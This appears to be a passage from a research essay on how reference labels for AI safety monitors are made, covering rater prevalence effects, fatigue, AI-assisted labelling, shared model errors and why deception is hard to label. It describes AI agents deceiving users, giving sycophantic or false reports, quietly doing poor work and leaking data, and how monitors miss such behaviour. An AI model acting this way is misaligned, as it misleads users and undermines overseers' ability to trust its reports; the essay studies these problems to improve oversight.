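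With feedback, people were clearly more conservative, meaning less willing to call a photograph melanoma, when melanoma was rare. Without feedback, their average criterion barely changed (0.34 when half the photographs showed melanoma and 0.31 when a fifth did), so the widening of categories that Levari and colleagues found did not reliably appear. Prevalence had little effect on d′, which measures how well people distinguished melanoma from non-melanoma.

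One batch also affected the next, which is more troubling for anyone who collects labels. After a batch with feedback and few melanomas, people were more conservative about calling melanoma in the next batch, and after one with feedback and many melanomas, they were more liberal. The effect persisted into the second half of the next batch and when more than two hours had passed. Batches without feedback had no clear effect on later ones. Wolfe compares the effect to education.

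Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, measured the same carry-over in 25 novices and 21 medical professionals who had to spot blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, in random order, and in each set the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images. The table shows the average criterion in the set without feedback.

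| Group | 50% blast cells | 20% blast cells |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who began without feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices who had already done the set with feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Professionals who began without feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals who had already done the set with feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 |

For the novices, the order of the two sets mattered far more than the prevalence in the set they were labeling. At their d′ of roughly 0.7, a criterion of −0.09 means catching about 67% of blast cells with a false alarm rate of 40%, and a criterion of 0.91 means catching about 29% with a false alarm rate of 10%. Two groups of equally able raters could therefore label the same images very differently because one group had previously worked on a set with feedback.

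The professionals were more accurate than the novices (79.7% against 67.7%), and their criterion shifted less when they received feedback. It still shifted significantly, both for those who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and for those who examined fewer than 500. The professionals also started out conservative, perhaps because abnormal cells are rare in their usual work. Caruso and colleagues, however, found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in the size of the shift. Experience made no clear difference in the skin-lesion study either, though only one of its doctors was a dermatologist.

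### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

Testers of AI monitors often use test sets in which half the records are harmful, because a random sample may contain no harmful records. If one record in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied how pressure from simulated bosses and colleagues affects AI agents, and used three automated judges to detect different kinds of misconduct. To validate each judge, three experts labelled records until the team had 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones. The judges classified 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of their records correctly.

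Accuracy on a balanced set can hide an imbalance between missed unsafe records and false flags on safe ones. The judge for detecting agents that quietly do poor work had 95.0% accuracy and an F1 score of 95.2%. With 100 records of each kind, those figures imply that it missed at most one unsafe record but wrongly flagged nine or ten safe ones. Such false flags would matter far more in ordinary traffic.

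The human labels also may not apply to settings where unsafe behaviour is rare, because it was common in this benchmark. Even without any bad influence, agents disclosed protected information in 16.5% of the runs where that was possible. The experts therefore probably saw harmful records much more often than one in a thousand, and a reviewer who sees them that rarely might label borderline records differently.

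Human sensitivity and specificity measured at one prevalence should not be reused at another, because both depend on the rater's criterion. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates how common a harm is, assumes that they stay the same when prevalence changes. Suppose the rater with a d′ of 2 has a neutral criterion in a balanced test, so her measured sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. She then labels ordinary traffic, where 2% of items are harmful, and her criterion rises by 0.75, so she labels about 5.1% of items harmful. With the rates from the balanced test, the correction estimates prevalence at −16%. With her rates on ordinary traffic, 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity, it gives the true 2%.

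Her d′ is a better candidate for reuse, since prevalence had no reliable effect on it in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. A tester can then measure her false alarm rate in the new setting, where harmless items are plentiful, and calculate the hit rate:

hit rate = Φ(d′ + z(false alarm rate))

Here Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If she flags 4% of items known to be harmless, z is −1.75 and her hit rate should be Φ(0.25), or 60%. This estimate assumes that the theory's two bell curves are equally wide and that the items are equally hard in both settings. If harm is subtler in ordinary traffic than in the test, d′ will be lower too. Results also vary between studies. The professionals who judged blood cells without feedback first had a higher d′ when blast cells were rare than when they were common.

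Staff who review only what a monitor flags see a third mix of harmful and harmless items. Lyu and colleagues point out that in many large hospitals a machine screens blood samples first, so the technologist sees a higher share of abnormal cells than the patients have. Similarly, a company that switched to a more precise monitor would show its reviewers a higher share of real harm. The reviewers might then confirm flags more readily, which would make the new monitor look more precise than it is.

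A direct way to check whether the mix of items affects judgments is to have raters label the same borderline items twice, once in a balanced batch and once among mostly harmless items. If the labels differ, neither set is automatically the gold standard. On a policy question, the policy's owner should decide the correct label.

### Vigilance and workload

In vigilance research, people who watch for signals over a long period also miss a larger share of them when the signals are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cautions that signals in these experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A rater can also reread a transcript, so lapses of attention may explain fewer of her misses. But she has to choose to reread it, and people tend to give up sooner when they search for rare targets.

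*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies people who approve or reject the actions of AI coding agents. Turan collected 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three reviewers then labelled the same actions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52, and Turan concludes that no single label is correct.

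The three reviewers, however, were personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The kappa of 0.52 therefore measures how well a model's labels agree across three sets of instructions. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one, which looks more like a difference in criterion than in understanding. We still don't know how often human engineers would disagree about these actions.

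The paper's claim about fatigue has a different basis, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability r falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of reviews − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 reviews. Turan combined this curve with a language model's risk scores for the 125 actions and varied how many actions went to the reviewer. When the reviewer saw all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when she saw only the riskiest 64%.

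This simulation can't confirm that reviewing less may be safer, though the idea is plausible. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a break or a night's sleep, so each unnecessary review permanently reduces the reviewer's attention. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed curve and proposes a study with real reviewers. Until someone runs such a study, the figures of 25 and 65 reviews are not a sound basis for setting the length of a labelling shift.

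### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed, including showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at, making them wait before they answer, and recording them on video. One group of researchers eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the object most like the target, but then people picked something in every image. The effect came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen object really was a target.

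Inserting items with known answers works better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. They then added 50 displays with a known target to the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the added displays. This helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no clear rise in false alarms. Spreading the 50 through the session worked about as well as a single block in the middle in which half the displays had targets.

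When students searched for both T and O but the inserted targets were all one letter, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. In a later eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared most often in the inserted displays. Planting file deletions in agent transcripts may therefore make reviewers better at noticing file deletions but not leaked passwords. Airports in many countries use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners afterwards that the threat was fictitious.

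*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), however, reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Evidence on second readers is mixed. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), working in pairs reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task, and in another experiment, giving each person a different type of target to look for also reduced misses. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader did not reduce the effect.

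Inserted items can also measure how well raters are doing, but frequent insertions change the raters' performance. The 50 extra targets in the letter experiment raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and Becker and colleagues think this apparent increase, not the feedback, produced the benefit. To measure how many harms its reviewers normally miss, a team should insert known cases rarely, as Evans and colleagues did with 100 mammograms over nine months. It should insert many if the goal is instead to help reviewers miss fewer harms.

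Truthful feedback after every item can make raters miss more harmful items when nearly every item is harmless, because it teaches them that harm is rare. The skin-lesion results suggest giving feedback in a practice batch with many harmful items instead. This should make raters more willing to flag items afterwards, but also increase false alarms. Some experimenters have reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had overlooked a target. That seems unwise for safety labels, because raters also learn from feedback what the policy means.

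There is less evidence on breaks. Levari and colleagues let students rest every 50 dots and the category still widened, but every student had this option, so the experiment can't show whether resting reduced the widening. Testers can at least shuffle the items so that a rater's drift doesn't mainly affect one type of harm or one monitor's output. They can also show a few borderline items both early and late in a session and count how many labels change.

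## Labels made with an AI's help

Because transcripts are long and raters tire, developers often have a model help with labelling. The model may suggest an answer, draft a label for a person to check, or label everything itself. This can save time and sometimes makes the labels more accurate. But raters who have seen a model's answer may repeat its mistakes, which makes their labels less useful for testing a monitor that makes the same mistakes.

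### What people and models get wrong on their own

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how far people and models could correct each other, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items ask whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether an agent behaved suspiciously. Others ask about cultural facts, pose reasoning puzzles or ask which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. The 416 participants, recruited through the crowd-work platform Prolific, gave 35,613 judgments. For each item, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the committee's answer.

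Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar.

The committee and Sonnet were wrong on the same items 22% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Error consistency between the committees and Sonnet comes to 0.39, far above the 0.07 between people and an image classifier in the cue-conflict experiment. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result fits the suspicion that language models share more of people's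 blind spots than those classifiers did.

The average hides large differences between tasks. Calculated from the published accuracies, the correlation between the committees' errors and Sonnet's is about 0.56 for the robot plans and 0.18 for the chatbot preferences. Whether people or Sonnet were more cautious also depended on the task. Among robot plans with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe plans that Sonnet accepted, so the difference was partly due to their greater caution. Sonnet was more suspicious than people of reports by a simulated trading agent. It wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people passed, and caught 4 deceptive ones that people missed.

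The 12.7% doesn't estimate how often people would correct a monitor in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models and rejected others that were too easy, including a test of hidden backdoors in code on which a model scored 95.8%. Only about 1,210 of the items, those on robot plans, deception and suspicious agents, closely resemble a monitor's work. Another 800 are chatbot preferences, where the answer counted as correct is the one preferred by a single user whose earlier conversation the raters could not see.

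### What changes when raters see a model's answer

In one kind of help, called Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw the candidates in random order and did not see Sonnet's top choice or its confidence. In the other, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers and had to answer the rest.

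Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Top-N and to 64.5% with delegation. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. Gains of 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points on the items that the models got right offset most or all of the loss.

On unsafe robot plans with detailed steps, unaided committees gave the right answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with delegation. Accuracy on the safe plans rose with the AI's help. The help therefore lowered the committees' sensitivity to unsafe plans and raised their specificity.

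Raters followed Sonnet's preference even when it was hidden from them. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one. In one case, a trading agent told its manager that it had received insider tips and considered them. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included an argument that the agent was trying to obscure why it made the trade. All three raters who saw that argument answered "deceptive", though on average they were less confident than the unaided raters.

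Delegation was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers. It left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing a model's work. For one pair of chatbot replies, Gemini generated a question about which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation" and filled in reply B. It also filled in "yes" for whether the two replies shared the same template text, but recommended B without taking this into account. All three aided raters chose B, while the three unaided raters and the user had chosen A.

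#### How far to trust the comparison

These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. Eleven people gave all the unaided answers on robot plans and 43 gave the answers with delegation, so a few unusual raters could account for some of the difference. Still, the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and the drops of about 15 points on the models' errors are large.

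A data-collection error initially created most of delegation's apparent advantage on the cultural questions. The software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of answers given with delegation, where the form restricted what people could type. The researchers then corrected the error.

Mistakes in the reference answers also affect the estimates, because when a reference answer is wrong, people who are rightly persuaded by a model appear to have copied its mistake. The researchers required at least 90% of the answers in each dataset to be correct, so up to 10% could be wrong. In one case, raters appeared to have followed the model in wrongly calling an agent suspicious, but the transcript showed the agent leaking data as the model had described.

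The raters were crowd workers paid about $15 for an estimated hour of work. Specialists who know a policy well might be better at resisting a bad suggestion, but the study did not test any.

### Why this matters more for a reference

Someone who uses a model as a decision aid mainly cares how often the final answer is right. By that standard, Gemini's help was useful and Sonnet's did little harm. But a reference label is meant to differ from the monitor's verdict when the monitor is wrong, and committees that had a model's help disagreed with the monitor in those cases much less often than unaided ones.

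The table shows how this would change a monitor's score. It uses the study's accuracies and assumes every item was a yes-or-no question, so two wrong answers always match. The last column treats the model that helped the raters as the monitor under test.

| Reference labels | Score of a monitor that is never wrong | Score of the helping model as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | Sonnet 65%, Gemini 63% |
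| Unaided committees | 62.5% | Sonnet 72%, Gemini 73% |
| Committees with Sonnet's candidates | 61.7% | Sonnet 82% |
| Committees with Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | Gemini 85% |

Even against labels made without AI help, Sonnet scores higher than a monitor that is never wrong, because the errors it shares with the labels inflate its score (see the section on label errors). When Sonnet helps make the labels, its score rises by another ten points, although it is no more accurate. A tester who checked only the labels' accuracy would see it fall by 0.8 points and probably conclude that the help was harmless.

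The calculated error consistency between the committees and the helping model rises with the model's help, from 0.39 to 0.61 for Sonnet and from 0.41 to 0.68 for Gemini. With help, people's mistakes resembled the model's about as closely as the two models' mistakes resembled each other. Adding raters would not solve this if they all saw the same suggestion. Using one company's model to help label a test of another's would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were correlated.

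### More research, more confidence in the wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether careful checking is a remedy. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

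After this research, participants were right 74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every answer. A second group, which also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to investigate, was right 73% of the time. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for one of them.

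Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But the difference matters when choosing raters, because a tester could have used a few questions with known answers to find the two best people in the unaided group, and could not have found anyone as good in the main groups.

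In an earlier experiment, 192 crowd workers each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model that had already answered exactly three of the four correctly. The workers' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, still below the model's 75%. On the question the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 workers ended with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In most of the others, the workers had noticed a contradiction in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. These methods will work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

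Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not reliably better, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Top-N also showed raters alternatives with reasons, but it did not have the same benefit.

Earlier work was more optimistic. In 2022, Bowman and others reported that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, shorter ones more often ended in a right answer. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

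The reanalysis suggests that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This would produce better results than the person or the model alone, even if nobody detected a mistake by the model, and the advantage would shrink as models became able to answer more of the questions people can. The message counts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. On reading comprehension, the other task in the 2022 study, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

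### How teams divide the labelling

Many labelling teams, including Pinterest's, now have a model label first and people review some or all of its labels. The results for delegation show the risk of letting reviewers see the model's answer. If reviewers change only 3% of the labels, the labels may have been excellent or the reviewers may have deferred to them. Dataset descriptions often don't make clear which happened. *SalamahBench* describes its 8,270 harmful prompts as "human-verified", which could mean either that people judged each prompt afresh or that they approved a model's label.

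#### People label only the uncertain items

Another approach is to have people label only the items the model is unsure about. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They gave human raters the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

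Help from the AI raised it further, to 91.3%, but only when raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had found without its reasoning or verdict. On the uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had judged wrongly.

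By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A team that tests its labelling interface on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

In this design, no person checked the other 1,638 sentences. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of them, roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best set of labels. A monitor that made the same confident mistakes would be scored as correct on every one. This is a form of verification bias, because the model determines which of its own verdicts people check.

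Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between a model's answer and a committee's, and found little benefit. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. On unsafe robot plans, a rule based on how consistently Sonnet answered missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

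#### People label only where models disagree

Some teams have two or more models label everything and send only their disagreements to people. This catches a mistake if at least one model avoids it. On the study's 3,163 test items, Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong 25.1% of the time. If these had all been yes-or-no questions, the two models would have disagreed on about 18% of them. Even if reviewers had resolved every disagreement correctly, only 74.9% of the labels would have been right. Nearly a third of the labels the models agreed on would have been wrong, and no person would have checked them.

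Those items were unusually hard, so the proportion would be much lower in most labelling work. A team can estimate the proportion by having people label a random sample of the agreed items without seeing either model's verdict.

#### Models do nearly all of it

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor that decides before each step whether an agent may continue. AI models helped make its training data at almost every stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna annotated existing agent transcripts step by step. In each unsafe transcript, it marked the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. It also classified the rule broken, how the agent went wrong, the resulting harm and the source of the pressure to misbehave, using 40 categories in all. Other language models then wrote new scenarios for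 types of harm that were rare in the data or that the monitor often missed, and a reviewing agent had to confirm the labels before a scenario was added.

Few human teams could annotate thousands of transcripts in such detail. The researchers trained the monitor on these labels and tested it on five separate benchmarks. Testing it against labels from the same process would measure how closely it imitates GPT-5.6 Luna, including any mistakes Luna makes.

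### Can a model supply the reference?

There are serious reasons to let a model supply the reference labels. The AI in the fact-checking study was more accurate than a majority of ordinary raters, and models often have more knowledge of medicine or code than the people a team can afford to hire. A model can read a whole log of 100,000 words and apply the same instructions to the last item as to the first. The fatigue effects described in the previous section are also less of a concern with a model.

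A model can be consistently wrong, however, and a test that uses its labels as the reference won't reveal the errors. The small model Qwen3.5-9B changed its verdict between repeated runs on 37.9% of 536 test questions. It gave the same verdict in all five runs on 62% of questions about suspicious agents, but this consistency was barely better than chance at showing which verdicts were right.

The main objection is that models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a statistic called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It extends error consistency, which counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. CAPA counts them as alike only to the extent that they give the same answer, and it accounts for the probability each model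 puts on each option. Its formula has the same form as kappa, but it defines observed and chance agreement differently.

For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. It is the sum, over all options, of one model's probability times the other's, averaged over the questions. If every question has n options, and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, then:

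chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The division by n − 1 reflects the assumption that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options and are always certain of their answers. Each is right on 70% of the questions, both are right on 60%, and both are wrong on 20%. Their error consistency is 0.52 whichever wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 0.58 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, but 0.31 if they do so only a third of the time. For monitors that output only "safe" or "unsafe", CAPA equals error consistency.

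Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers that 39 models gave to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The bias extended to similar models from other developers, so excluding a judge's own relatives from a comparison does not solve the problem.

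The researchers then compared 130 models on two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a panel of the best models will provide less and less independent checking, just as people come to rely on such panels for material they can't judge themselves.

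Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the trend. A nearly perfect model mostly "fails" on questions where the key is wrong, and other nearly perfect models will give the same correct answer. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the comparison used multiple-choice questions, not safety labels. But the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, both newer models, shows that strong models from different companies can share many errors on safety-related tasks.

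A reference's independence from the monitor can matter more than its accuracy. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini correctly answered about 24% of the test questions that Sonnet got wrong. Unaided committees correctly answered about 37% of them, even though their overall accuracy was slightly lower than Gemini's. Across the full set of items, committees that had seen Sonnet's suggestions correctly answered only about 21% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

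## Hidden intentions and long agent transcripts

Suppose an AI agent tells its user that every test passed, although the log shows that one failed. A reviewer who reads the log can label the statement false. Judging whether the agent lied is harder, because it may have misread the output, and the log may contain nothing that distinguishes a lie from a mistake. Adding raters, giving them more time or asking a better question improves a label only if the item contains the evidence needed to answer.

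### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a deception detector, a monitor that reports when a model is trying to deceive someone. They reason that testers can measure a detector's misses and false alarms only on examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that such a label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so an honest mistake doesn't count. They argue that a model's behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and goals, which makes it hard to label confidently. They conclude that existing tests can't show whether a detector would catch the most worrying kind of deception, by a capable model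 trying to avoid detection.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Smith and colleagues defend it by comparing models with animals. If a dog creeps towards an unattended plate, we can assume it wants the food and infer that it thinks nobody is watching. We can guess any one of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. But we see only a language model's actions, and researchers disagree about what it wants, or whether it wants anything.

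A man who denies taking a watch and then hides it has shown by his actions what he believes. A chatbot can act in a conversation only by producing more text, so when it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, nothing shows which statement, if either, it believes.

### Transcripts that fit several readings

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants, much as an opossum plays dead without thinking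 about what predators believe. Smith and colleagues consider a habit more likely because the training was so narrow. To distinguish the two, they recommend changing what a model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

Another case comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models say what they believe, not whether their beliefs are correct. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must answer the President's questions after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer with "I snap to attention", described its own unflinching gaze and promised that all the documents were secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the answer reads like a short story, and writing a character's lie isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini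 who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI researcher or engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. They concede that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

A similar doubt applies to the simulated trading agent from the previous section, whose reports crowd workers judged. In a well-known test of this kind, the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot, so the model could be playing that role when it sends its boss a false report.

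A wrong answer can also be a clumsy refusal. In an early version of one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help him build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. A wrong letter looks like a lie if the model normally answers the question correctly. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add this explanation, although Gemma may have intended to deceive and been unable to avoid explaining.

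Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its *MASK* characters when told that it could stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not make it persist in the claim in the same way, so Smith and colleagues suspect that the original prompt had changed its belief. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though Gemini contradicts it in other conversations.

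Three annotators could easily agree that any of these transcripts was deceptive, and all be wrong.

One could reply that the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver makes little sense for a language model. It learned to imitate many writers, and the helpful assistant may itself be just the role that later training made most likely. On this view, the useful question is whether the model would drop the role if the stakes were real. That is a better question for safety, but testing it requires a situation the model takes to be real, and the *MASK* results suggest that such situations are hard to fake.

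### Possible ways around the problem

The best answer to the argument is probably to ignore intention and test only whether the model said something it believed to be false. For many plain facts, testers can find out what a model believes by rephrasing the question and checking whether the model relies on the fact in other tasks. Knowing that a model has contradicted its own belief is useful even if nobody knows why. Smith and colleagues call the approach promising, but point out that role-play and prompts that change beliefs cause problems for it too. It should work better for stable facts, such as the capital of France, than for claims about the model's own goals or identity.

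Testers can also label transcripts using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But if testers label every other transcript honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model doesn't put into words. The test would then reward a monitor that merely looks for talk of deception.

Testers can also train a model to lie about something specific. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the words without any belief about the sky. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden belief and deny it in their answers. One of them believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms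 when she asks for a French translation of a sentence about herself, but says no when she asks whether it knows her gender. The translation is evidence that the model is lying, and ordinary conversations lack such evidence.

A monitor that read these models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Three detectors that used the models' internal activity or answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues warn that the comparison favours the first monitor, because they had used the reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs. They also describe any such test as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting.

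Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words, though they expect many apparent deceptions by agents to be habits as well. They also don't rule out that detectors built on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but nobody can check this without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception.

### Recording the belief first

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried the belief-based approach at scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Their dataset, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance by giving the model a role or threatening to delete it if it did too well at chess. An answer that contradicted the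 recorded belief was a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full background information, which changed about 25% of the labels.

Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's mistaken opinion. The original labels counted any switch to the user's view as a lie, but an unsure model also changes its answers at random. Suppose that, when given a hint about the user's opinion on 1,000 questions, a model switches towards that opinion 150 times and away from it 100 times. If random switches are equally common in both directions, about 100 of the 150 apparent lies happened by chance. The labels were least stable, at 46%, for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself.

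The 25% measures how often two labelling methods disagreed, not how many of the final labels are right. The methods also used slightly different criteria. The first step tested whether an answer contradicted the model's own earlier answer. GPT-5's instructions were to ignore intent and look for conflicts with the evidence or known facts, while excusing honest mistakes.

For the human check, one annotator labelled only five to ten items in each of seven categories, which did not include self-sycophancy. GPT-5's labels matched hers on 53 of the 65 items, and agreement ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

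This uncertainty makes their main result hard to interpret. After training on some types of lie, a detector ranked a lie above a truthful answer 95% of the time for those types, but only 70% to 75% of the time for new ones. The detector may have learned superficial features of each setting. Some of the labelled "lies" may also have been habits, random changes or altered beliefs, in which case the types had less in common than if they had all been lies. The researchers consider both explanations plausible.

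### What a transcript reviewer has to reconstruct

Agents leave better evidence than chatbots because their actions change files and systems, but the evidence is scattered. A reviewer has to work out what the user permitted, what state the system was in before each action, what the action changed, and what the agent said about it afterwards. If an agent deletes a folder at step 300, the user may have approved the deletion at step 12, or the agent may have created the folder itself at step 290.

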